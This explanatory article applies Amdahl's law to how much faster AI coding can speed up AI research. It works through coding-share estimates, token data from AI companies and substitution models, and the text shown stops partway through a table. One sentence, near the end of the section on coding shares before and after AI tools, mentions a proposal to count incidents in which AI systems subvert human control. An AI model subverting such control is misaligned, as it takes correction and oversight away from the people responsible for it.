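# How far faster coding alone can speed up AI research: the limit set by Amdahl's law

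## Amdahl's law and the steps of AI research

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering. When one part of a process gets faster, the time the other parts take limits how much faster the whole process can get. If one task takes up half of an hour-long job, doing that task instantly still leaves half an hour of work.

Amdahl's law matters for AI research because AI systems now do much of the coding. As of May 2026, Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But research also involves choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting the results. Amdahl's law uses the share of time spent on coding to calculate the most that faster coding alone can speed up research.

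### How an AI research project runs

An expert workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, used "AI R&D" to mean scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Much of that work begins with a question. A researcher might suspect, for example, that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) would get better at arithmetic if it were trained on easy examples before hard ones. The researcher then designs an experiment, deciding how large a model to use, what to compare it with, and what score would count as an improvement. The next step is coding, in which the researcher changes the program that trains the model, writes a script to prepare the data and a test for the finished model, and debugs all of it.

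The experiment is usually a training run, in which a program repeatedly feeds data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. This takes computing power, or compute, which comes from clusters of specialised chips. *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the annual review of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, describes compute as essential both for large training runs and for the experiments that lead to further progress. Someone has to watch the run because it can crash or go wrong halfway. When it ends, the researcher reads the results and decides whether to drop the idea, repeat the test on a larger model, try a variation, or build the change into the company's next product, and then the cycle starts again.

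Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the cycle into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and the phases into more than sixty tasks. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. Coding fills much of the "build" phase, but researchers also write code to launch runs and plot results. Engineering includes more than coding. Anthropic also counts setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering, and distinguishes all three from research, which means deciding what experiments to run and interpreting the results.

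AI agents can now go through the middle of the cycle alone. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* uses "agent" to mean a system that relies on a language model for its reasoning and adds features such as a working memory or tool use. As a standard exercise, Anthropic has each new model make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as it can without failing any of the tests for correct results. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

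Anthropic's staff had set the goal and the measure of success in advance, but much research starts without either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, names two obstacles that a benchmark of research engineering leaves out: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and they wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

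### The law and its limit

In 1967, some engineers wanted to build faster computers by connecting many processors, so that each could work on its own piece of a problem at the same time. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that part of the work could not be split up in this way (Amdahl 1967). For about ten years, 40% of the instructions that computers executed had gone to "data management housekeeping", the bookkeeping around the calculation, and this work appeared to be sequential, with each step depending on the one before. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that any design could cut it to a third of its size. If housekeeping were halved to a fifth of the work, no number of extra processors could make the machine more than five times faster. Amdahl put the upper limit at five to seven times.

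Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the formula that now carries his name takes only a few lines to derive. Let the coding share, f, be the fraction of researchers' working time, before AI tools, that went to writing, changing and debugging code. Let the coding uplift, s, be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding work. Take the time that a project needed before AI as 1. Coding then took f, and everything else took 1 − f. AI cuts the coding time to f/s and leaves the rest alone, so the project now takes (1 − f) + f/s. The speedup of the whole, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

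S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows without bound, f/s shrinks towards zero, and S approaches its limit:

1 / (1 − f)

The limit on the overall speedup depends only on the share of research time that originally went to work other than coding, however good the coding agent becomes.

*Amdahl's law and agentic coding* gives the example of a recipe with 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting, so the share f is one quarter. Pre-cut vegetables reduce the preparation to one minute, a fifteenfold speedup, but the whole meal only drops from 60 minutes to 46, a speedup of 1.30. With no preparation at all, the speedup would be 1.33.

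| Coding share f | s = 2 | s = 10 | s without bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

When the coding share is low, most of the gain comes from the first increases in coding uplift. With a coding share of 0.5, an uplift of 3 gives a speedup of 1.5, but reaching 1.9 takes an uplift of 19. With a share of 0.9, an uplift of 10 gives a speedup of about 5.3, well short of the limit of 10. The limit is also much more sensitive to the coding share when the share is high. Raising the share from 0.5 to 0.55 moves the limit from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the limit from 10 to 20, so a small error in estimating how researchers spend their time can double the estimated limit.

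As an invented example, suppose the arithmetic experiment takes a researcher 100 hours: 10 to choose the question and read earlier studies, 10 to design the experiment, 50 to write and debug code, 8 to launch and watch the runs, 14 to analyse the results, and 8 to write them up and decide on the next step. An agent that makes coding ten times faster cuts the 50 hours to 5, so the project takes 55 hours, a speedup of 1.82. An agent that codes instantly would save only 5 more hours, raising the speedup to 2. Cutting the analysis time by a third would save almost as much.

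The speedup depends on whether one counts the researcher's working hours or the project's total elapsed time. If the same researcher also sits idle for 60 hours while the cluster finishes its runs, the project takes 160 hours. Instant coding shortens it to 110, a speedup of 1.45.

Real agents will also fall short of an infinite coding uplift as long as people have to direct them. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to the work a person does alongside an agent, which includes telling it what to do, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing up the task. In Liang's model, all of this work grows in proportion to the size of the task. In one simulation, an agent that correctly guessed 99% of what the person wanted cut human effort from 1.05 units per decision to 0.06, a roughly 17-fold reduction, and most of the remaining effort was checking. Liang acknowledges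 that the proportionality is an assumption. It could fail because automated tests can take over much of the checking, and an agent that learned while it worked would need less and less instruction.

### What the law assumes

Amdahl's formula rests on four assumptions, and research can violate every one of them.

Amdahl's law takes the amount of work as fixed, but researchers who can code faster may attempt more, or put the saved time into other work. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, raised this objection about computers. His team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. They had enlarged the problems to suit the machine, as users normally do with a faster computer, and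 compared the result with the time a single processor would have needed for the larger problem. Both calculations are correct, because Amdahl's formula gives the time saved on the old problem, while Gustafson's figures give the extra work that fits into the same time. Similarly, Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as clean-up work that engineers had put off for years.

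The formula also adds up the times of the steps, which assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. But researchers often write code for one experiment while another is running, and eliminating coding that already fits within a training run saves no calendar time.

A third assumption is that the other steps take as long as before. AI may speed up design and analysis too, which would raise the ceiling, but faster coding may also create more work for people in later steps. Anthropic reports that as it produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, which it calls a signature of Amdahl's law. If extra review added 10 hours to the invented project, instant coding would leave 60 hours of work instead of 50, and the ceiling would fall from 2 to 1.67. Amdahl granted that computer designers had overcome one bottleneck after another, but he argued that the remaining ones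 were still there because they were not easy to remove.

Finally, the formula assumes that the final product stays the same when coding gets faster. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* warns that language models write bugs as quickly as they write code, which can require more repetitions of the cycle before anything works. Some of the additional code may also be worth little. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, gives examples from his colleagues' work: a program that draws a map of all the tasks in a project, or a complete second statistical analysis for one sanity check.

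### Four speeds

People who write about AI speeding up AI research may mean any of four quantities, and a figure for one does not apply to the others.

Coding uplift, the s in the formula, is the narrowest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term for the speedup that AI gives to software engineers at the leading AI companies. The volume of code is a poor measure of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

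Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output, as if the researcher did everything that much faster. When AI helps only with coding and the four assumptions hold, researcher uplift equals S in Amdahl's formula.

Software progress is improvement in AI that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods rather than from more training compute. Better software lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of the field's switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Faster researchers do not speed up software progress in proportion, because they need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55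 times research compute to the power 0.45.

Overall capabilities progress is the rate at which models get better from any cause, including software progress and growth in training compute.

Kwa's estimates of the speedup shrink as he moves from code output to overall research. From Anthropic's eightfold code output and a coding share of one half, he calculates a researcher uplift of 2.83. This is above Amdahl's ceiling of 2 because his model lets extra code partly make up for other kinds of work. With the exponents Tadepalli uses and no additional compute, the 2.83 becomes a speedup of 1.77 in research and development as a whole. Kwa presents the modelling as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Overall AI progress would speed up even less than research does, because it also depends on training compute. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*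 estimates that tripling the speed of research labour would make overall AI progress roughly 1.6 times as fast, or 1.8 times if compute for experiments were not a constraint. The 1.8 comes from tripling the pace of two-fifths of AI progress and leaving three-fifths at the old pace (0.4 × 3 + 0.6).

Applying the same rules of thumb in sequence gives a rough estimate of how much doubling coding speed would accelerate AI progress. At a coding share of one half, a coding uplift of 2 gives a researcher uplift of 1.33, which makes software progress about 1.17 times as fast and overall capabilities progress about 1.07 times as fast. The exponents and shares are open to dispute, but under any plausible choice of them, doubling coding speed falls far short of doubling overall progress.

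In November 2026 METR published two figures that are easy to confuse. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This figure measures researcher uplift on a single task of fixed size relative to an older AI model, so it does not give the gain over working without AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This second figure measures overall capabilities progress, which depends on everything that goes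 into a better model.

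## How much of researchers' time goes to coding

The limit 1 / (1 − f) is only as accurate as the estimate of f, and the estimates are rough. Nobody seems to have timed AI researchers at work before AI tools arrived. The available figures come from researchers' guesses about their own time and, since 2026, from AI companies' records of what their agents do, which don't measure how researchers spend their time.

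### Interviews from before the agents

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes the work before coding agents took hold. It draws on hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers, conducted for Epoch AI. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial AI labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Half had helped develop large language models, and two described their jobs as mostly management. The interviews can show what a researcher's week contains, but the sample is too small and varied to give an average for the leading AI companies.

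Owen divided the researchers' work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, alongside communicating and studying other people's work. Most of the coding falls under "designing experiments", which he split into building a first working version, making an existing system more efficient, and debugging. The stages overlap, since a researcher debugging a new program has to guess at a cause and test the guess, which is a small research cycle within the coding. One participant expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method.

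All eight researchers said engineering and debugging take a lot of time. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses matter a great deal to a project, but these tasks seemed to take little time on their own. Owen could not say how little, because planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments.

Participants gave numbers only when Owen asked them to imagine an AI agent that could carry out a well-defined experiment alone. In his example, the agent would change the attention mechanism of an existing model (the part that relates each piece of a text to the others) to a version that needs less computation because it skips most of the comparisons, then retrain and test the model. One participant said that such an agent would automate 60% of their time, but they had spent at least a month programming variants of this change, so the example matched their job unusually well. Another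 thought the agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If that means five working days in three months, the agent would save about 8% of the time. Five of the eight participants leaned towards the first view and three towards the second.

Neither answer measures exactly the coding share, f. The imagined agent also launches the experiment and reports the results, which f excludes. It does not do open-ended engineering, where nobody has specified the change in advance, though f includes that work. So the 60% could be too high or too low for the formula.

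One of the more pessimistic participants described a gain of 20 to 50% as an optimistic upper bound for AI that assists a human programmer. This forecast alone doesn't reveal what share of researchers' time goes to coding, because under Amdahl's law the total gain also depends on how much faster coding becomes. A speedup of 1.5 would follow from a coding share of one third and instant coding, or from a share of 0.6 and coding that is 2.25 times faster. The second reading is at least as plausible, since a person would still be involved in the coding.

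These interviews are especially useful because they took place in August 2024, when researchers had coding assistants but still did most of the implementation themselves. Their answers therefore come close to describing work before AI tools. Owen called the time estimates approximate and speculative, and suggested that a later study record researchers' screens to measure how they spend their time.

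### The working figure of one half

The coding share of one half in Kwa's calculations is the median answer of people he asked. Amdahl's limit is then 2.

A median is a sensible way to summarize the share of time researchers spend coding. Suppose three people answer 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Their speedup limits are 1.4, 2 and 5, so the median share gives the median limit. With averages, the result depends on whether shares or limits are averaged. The average share of 0.53 gives a limit of 2.1, while the three limits average 2.8 because the person who codes most of the day pulls the average up. But a median hides the spread, and a gap between 0.3 and 0.8 would matter more for a forecast than the exact median.

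Kwa's estimate of half agrees with what some of Owen's participants implied about their own hours. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because both figures rest on people's impressions of their own work.

### From a list of tasks to a count of tokens

A better estimate needs a detailed list of what researchers do. The O\*NET database is too coarse for this. Its entry for computer and information research scientists, the nearest occupation to an AI researcher, has 15 tasks, and the first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could cover nearly everything in the job.

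Epoch AI drew up its finer list in June 2026 from earlier literature and brainstorming. Its six phases cover the following work:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications
- **Build:** code and datasets
- **Run:** training and test runs, hardware, and the systems that serve customers
- **Analyse:** experiments, models, their use after release, and outside research
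- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions

The team split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It considered arranging the list by stage of model training, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared under several stages.

Each task also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are the team's own judgements, and the team calls them quite subjective.

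Epoch AI's post lists tasks without the hours each one takes, so counting the tasks doesn't show what share of researchers' time goes to coding. Writing the code for an experiment might take half a week and writing a memo of the main findings an hour, yet each could be a single entry. Someone with the right records could add the hours to the list. Epoch AI suggested using the list to ask researchers how much AI helps with each task and to sort a company's internal AI usage by task.

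OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) did the second of these, sorting the output of the company's researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's categories. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share.

The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026) gives figures in tokens for eight of the categories. A token is a piece of text about the size of a short word, and AI companies use tokens to count what a language model writes. The percentages are shares of the total for these eight categories.

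| Category | Tokens per researcher per day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and infrastructure code | 198,200 | 37% |
| Technical help and review | 158,800 | 29% |
| Launching, monitoring and debugging runs | 133,100 | 25% |
| Analysing experiment results | 40,200 | 7% |
| Planning research and experiments | 5,100 | 0.9% |
| Deciding what to focus on | 2,300 | 0.4% |
| Decisions on computing and staffing | 1,500 | 0.3% |
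| Decisions to continue or stop work | 200 | 0.04% |

The newspaper describes the largest figures as jumps between late January and early August, so it is unclear whether they are August levels or increases since January.

### Why tokens are not hours

The table counts agents' tokens, so it doesn't show how researchers divide their time. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A researcher can spend a week deciding whether to abandon a project without asking an agent anything. The categories with the fewest tokens may well now take up the most human time.

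The number of tokens that replaces an hour of human work also varies enormously from task to task. An agent that checked the log of a training run every five minutes for twelve hours, writing 200 tokens each time, would produce 28,800 tokens and save someone perhaps half an hour of glancing at a screen. A program of the same length could take a person a week or more to write.

Token counts have also grown far faster than researchers' working hours could. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases that growth rate on usage valued at the prices outside customers pay. If agents started monitoring runs around the clock, the share of tokens used for code would fall even if researchers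 spent just as much time coding.

Averages per researcher are also a poor guide to the typical researcher. OpenAI reports that in mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent output a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. A minority who run many agents can therefore determine the overall proportions. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

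One piece of OpenAI's evidence concerns human time. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Colleagues also said that agents were very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Help from agents saves time for both the person with the problem and the person who used to help, but a narrow definition of coding would not count either saving.

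### Researchers' time in late 2026

The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, counts how researchers allocate their time as one of the inputs to research, along with their use of agents and the cost of agents relative to human labour. By then researchers' working days had changed a great deal. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. At the busiest point of an average day, over two thirds of researchers had four or more agents working at once. Someone who supervises four agents spends much of the day giving instructions and reading results, and it is hard to say how much of that is coding. Any split of hours from this period describes the work that agents have left to people, so f has to be estimated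 from how researchers split their time before they used agents this way.

The same study includes a survey that gives indirect evidence about the earlier split. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If the staff would be gone for the same three months, and a team's output is proportional to its size, then 60 people with agents do the work of 100 without them, a researcher uplift of 1.67. If coding alone produced that uplift, f would have to be at least 0.4, or exactly 0.4 if coding had become instant. But agents also help with monitoring and analysis, so f could be lower, and the respondents did not actually have to give up any staff.

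Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, weighting tasks by human working time, which is the right unit. According to The Rundown AI, that share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, which is close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It also differs from the share of researchers' time spent on coding, because it includes any work that Claude leads and excludes coding in which Claude only assists.

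The next table puts each of these figures into Amdahl's formula. For the tokens, it shows what would follow if they were hours.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Share | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, highest individual answer | 2024 | Well-defined experiments, from code to results | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Owen, lowest individual answer | 2024 | The same, read as five days in three months | 0.08 | 1.08 |
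| Kwa, median of people asked | 2026 | Coding | 0.50 | 2 |
| OpenAI's survey of 101 people | 2026 | Inferred from the headcount trade, if all the gain came from coding | at least 0.40 | at least 1.67 |
| Anthropic's measure | August 2026 | Work that Claude leads | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| OpenAI's tokens | August 2026 | Code only | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's tokens | August 2026 | Code and runs | 0.61 | 2.6 |
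| OpenAI's tokens | August 2026 | Code, runs and technical help | 0.91 | 10.9 |

Only Kwa's figure is a direct estimate of f. For people who spend their days on experiments, Kwa's estimate of one half and the 60% from Owen's interviews suggest that faster coding alone can speed up their work by at most roughly 2 to 2.5 times. This is the most defensible range at present, but it is based on a handful of personal estimates. Coding could take a much higher share of staff time at an AI company that employs many specialised engineers.

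### Which hours count as coding

Much of the disagreement comes from how coding is defined, and whether it includes debugging makes the largest difference. One of Owen's participants said that debugging took up about 70% of coding time, if it includes everything after the code first fails. If coding takes half of all working hours, debugging would then fill 35% of those hours and writing code only 15%. Leaving out debugging would lower the limit on the overall speedup from 2 to 1.18.

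The definition of f used here includes debugging, but the boundary between coding and analysis is blurred. Some bugs stop the program and produce an error message. Others let it run to the end and give a wrong answer, and one participant described mathematically wrong results with no visible error. Finding the cause of a wrong answer takes the same reasoning as interpreting an experiment, so one person might record the time as coding and another as analysis.

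The time spent on launching and watching runs depends heavily on the scale of the work. Owen's participants with small experiments barely mentioned it. Those who trained large models described a serious burden. One kept a spreadsheet of training jobs, and another said that much of the work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which research papers rarely mention. In the invented 100-hour project, counting the 8 hours of launching and watching as coding would raise coding's share from 0.5 to 0.58 and the speedup limit from 2 to 2.4. Epoch AI lists this work under "run", separately from code. It puts datasets in the same phase as code, although choosing and cleaning data can take considerable effort that is not programming.

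Some coding time is also thinking time. A participant in Owen's interviews argued that in truly new work, writing the program yourself forces you to notice each decision, and that you need this knowledge later when something goes wrong. If an agent writes the program, the researcher may have to spend some of the saved time studying it. If a quarter of the saved coding hours went to reading or planning instead, a coding share of 0.5 would be equivalent to a share of 0.375, and the limit on the speedup would fall from 2 to 1.6. This would affect exploratory research more than routine engineering, and no one has measured the size of the effect.

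Job titles are a poor guide to who codes. One of the eight participants called most positions in AI "a combination of research and engineering whether or not that's actually your title". The more senior participants spent less time on engineering because they managed others. A company-wide average can therefore mislead. In an invented lab, ten engineers code for 80% of their time and five researchers for 30%. Together they spend 63% of their time coding, so faster coding alone could make them at most 2.7 times faster. But the limit is 5 times for the engineers and only 1.4 times for the researchers. If the engineers depend on the researchers for experiments to build, and cannot take over their other work, the lab's speedup will be closer to the researchers' limit.

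Coding's share also depends on whether it is measured against researchers' hours, elapsed time or spending. In the invented project, coding takes half of the researcher's hours but only 31% of the elapsed time, which includes 60 idle hours of waiting. If a company spends three dollars on research computing for every dollar of researchers' wages, and half of those wages pay for coding, then coding accounts for an eighth of the budget. Free coding would cut the cost of the same research by an eighth, but the spending share can't be used to work out how much sooner the research would finish.

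### Shares before and after AI tools

The most serious source of confusion is that AI shrinks the share from which its effect is calculated. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing part of researchers' effort. If people do the same work as before, only faster, the new coding share f′ follows from the original share and the coding uplift:

f′ = (f/s) / ((1 − f) + f/s)

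In the invented project, a tenfold uplift cuts coding from 50 hours out of 100 to 5 hours out of 55. A survey taken at that point would find a coding share of 9%, for which Amdahl's formula gives a limit of 1.1. That is correct for how much faster the project could still get, but far too low as an estimate of AI coding's total possible contribution, because it leaves out the speedup of 1.82 that has already happened. Multiplying the two gives the original limit of 2.

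The equation also works in reverse, so that a present-day share can be converted into the original one:

f = s f′ / (1 − f′ + s f′)

The result depends strongly on how much AI has sped up coding, which is uncertain. A coding share of 30% today implies an original share of 56% if AI has tripled the speed of coding, and 81% if it has made coding ten times faster. The corresponding limits on the overall speedup are 2.3x and 5.3x.

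The conversion fails if researchers fill the saved time with more coding. Someone who spent half of each day coding before AI, and still does while working ten times faster, has an original share of 0.5, but the equation gives 0.91. METR (2026) describes a related problem in a survey of technical workers. It distinguishes the value that AI adds from the speed it adds, and gives the example of an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher much longer to build without AI but isn't very important to the project. An estimate of the old coding share based on how long today's code would have taken to write by hand would count the whole dashboard, even though the researcher would probably never have built it without AI.

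Better records would settle much of this. A proposal from March 2026 recommends that AI companies and outside organisations, with support from governments, track how researchers allocate their time, along with other indicators of automation such as the share of research spending that goes to capital and the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. For use in Amdahl's formula, the time records would need to separate writing code, debugging, running experiments and reviewing agents' work, and to cover engineers and researchers separately. Because AI had already changed the work by 2026, a company would also have to measure how much faster AI makes coding to work out what share of time coding took before AI. It could do this by having some of its staff do a sample of ordinary tasks without AI.

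## What happens when time saved on coding goes to other work

The limit of 2 that Amdahl's law gives when coding is half the work applies only if each project needs the same mix of code, planning, design and analysis as before. Researchers have little reason to keep to that mix once coding is fast. In the arithmetic experiment, the researcher might once have spent two days working out which order of training examples was most promising, and then coded only that one. With an agent, it may be quicker to code five orders and see which does best, if there is enough computing power to run them. The extra code replaces some of the thinking, and the researcher can spend the saved time on something else.

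How far this raises the limit depends on how well code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Kwa's examples, left and right shoes can hardly replace each other, since a second left shoe is useless without a second right one, while butter and margarine can do so easily.

### How the ceiling moves

Kwa uses a standard economic formula with a constant elasticity of substitution. Let c be the amount of code a researcher produces and w the amount of all other work, each as a multiple of its level before AI, so that both start at 1. Output Y is then:

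Y = [f·c^ρ + (1 − f)·w^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The researcher has a fixed number of hours, and an hour of coding now yields s times as much code. To get the most output, the researcher moves hours between coding and other work until one more hour of either would add the same amount. At that point the ratio of code to other work, c/w, has risen by a factor of s^σ. Putting this back into the formula gives the researcher uplift, R:

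R = [f·s^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, both exponents become −1 and the formula simplifies to 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s), which is Amdahl's law. The law is therefore the special case in which code cannot replace any other work.

The exponent 1/(σ − 1) is undefined when σ is 1, but as σ approaches 1 the formula approaches R = s^f, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. Here R has no upper limit as s grows. If the coding share f is one half, R is the square root of s, so making coding a hundred times faster makes the researcher ten times as productive.

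Between these values there is a ceiling, but it is higher than Amdahl's. As s grows without bound, s^(σ−1) shrinks to zero, and R approaches:

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

This is Amdahl's limit raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). If f and σ are both 0.5, the limit is 2 squared, or 4. The table gives R for a coding share of one half.

| σ | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | s without bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
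| 0.25 | 1.35 | 2.03 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.69 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |

The value of σ has little effect on a researcher's productivity when AI only doubles coding speed. When coding is a hundred times faster, the researcher could be twice as productive or ten times as productive, depending on σ.

Suppose the hypothetical researcher, who used to split 100 hours evenly between coding and other work, can now code ten times faster. If σ is 0, the best plan is to spend 9 hours coding and 91 on other work, which produces 1.82 times as much of both. If σ is 0.5, the best plan is to spend 24 hours coding, which produces 4.8 times as much code and 1.5 times as much other work, for an uplift of 2.31. If σ is 1, the hours stay evenly split, and the researcher produces ten times as much code and the same amount of other work, for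 an uplift of 3.16.

The assumption that σ stays constant is hard to believe at extreme coding speeds. With σ at 1, making coding a million times faster would make a researcher a thousand times as productive, with no more planning or analysis than before. More probably, researchers would first replace the work that code replaces easily, and σ would fall as that work ran out. We therefore can't infer that the research speedup has no ceiling from a value of σ that fits a tenfold coding uplift.

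### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

Gustafson made the same point in words when he objected that people with a faster computer take on bigger problems. In AI research, the bigger problem might be an experiment with more variations or more thorough tests.

Suppose half of a researcher's time went to coding before AI, AI makes coding five times faster, and σ is 1, so the researcher still codes for half of each week. For the tasks that filled a week before AI, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.67. Gustafson's method uses the tasks that fill a week now. Without AI, they would take three weeks, including two and a half weeks of coding, so the speedup is 3. The researcher's output has risen by a factor of the square root of 5, or about 2.24.

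Amdahl's figure is too low as a measure of output because it leaves out the benefit of choosing a new mix of tasks. Gustafson's is too high because it counts the additional code as worth the time it would have taken to write without AI. The researcher would not have spent those two and a half weeks writing that code, so it can't all have been worth that much time.

### What eight times as much code implies

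Outsiders can't observe how much faster coding has become at an AI company, but they sometimes learn how much code its staff produce. Kwa's July 2026 analysis starts from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported. Anthropic sometimes gives the baseline as 2024 and sometimes as a longer period starting in 2021. Using 2024 or 2021–2024 makes little difference, because output per engineer was constant over those years.

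If M is the factor by which code output has risen, and researchers divide their time in the best way, then:

M = s^σ · R^(1−σ)

The second factor, R^(1−σ), is the growth in other work, and s^σ is how much more code has grown than other work. Together with the formula for R, this makes it possible to choose a value of σ and solve for both the coding uplift and the researcher uplift. With M at 8 and f at 0.5, Kwa gets these results:

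| σ | Coding uplift s | Share of hours now spent coding | Researcher uplift R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The researcher uplift stays near 2.8 because the other two columns offset each other. If code is a poor replacement for other work, people shift their hours away from coding, so they could only have produced eight times as much code if coding had become enormously faster, which would also have freed a lot of time. If code is a good replacement, they shift hours towards it, and a much smaller coding uplift is enough to explain the same output.

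The close agreement is partly luck. When σ is near 1, its effect on the result is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to that.

Under the strict form of Amdahl's law, where σ is 0, useful code cannot rise eightfold at this coding share, because extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Even if coding took no time at all, other work could only expand from half of the hours to all of them, so both it and useful code could at most double. In general, M cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), so it could reach 8 only if coding took at least seven-eighths of the time before AI. With a coding share near one half, an eightfold rise means that either code can replace some of the other work or Anthropic's staff are producing a lot of code that adds nothing.

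Kwa takes the first view and uses the table to set a lower bound on σ. He considers it reasonable to believe that coding is less than 23 times faster and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher. The bound depends on these two guesses and on the assumption that people divide their time well. Anthropic could test the second guess by recording how its contributors spend their hours.

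*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated a much lower elasticity, 0.25, from data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub. That estimate is for AI and human effort in producing software, such as an agent's code and a person's review of it, not for code and other research work, so it doesn't directly contradict Kwa's bound. If 0.25 did apply to code and other research work, the ceiling would be 2.52, and an eightfold rise in code would require coding to be about 270 times faster. The researcher uplift would still be about 2.5, so σ matters much less for estimating the gain by mid-2026 than for estimating how much further it can go.

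### What forty-five times as much code implies

In October 2026 Anthropic published a much larger figure in its prospectus for selling shares to the public. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the three months to 30 September as in 2024. Solving the same equations with M at 45 gives very different results:

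| σ | Coding uplift s | Share of hours now spent coding | Researcher uplift R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 32,000 | 0.07% | 2.7 |
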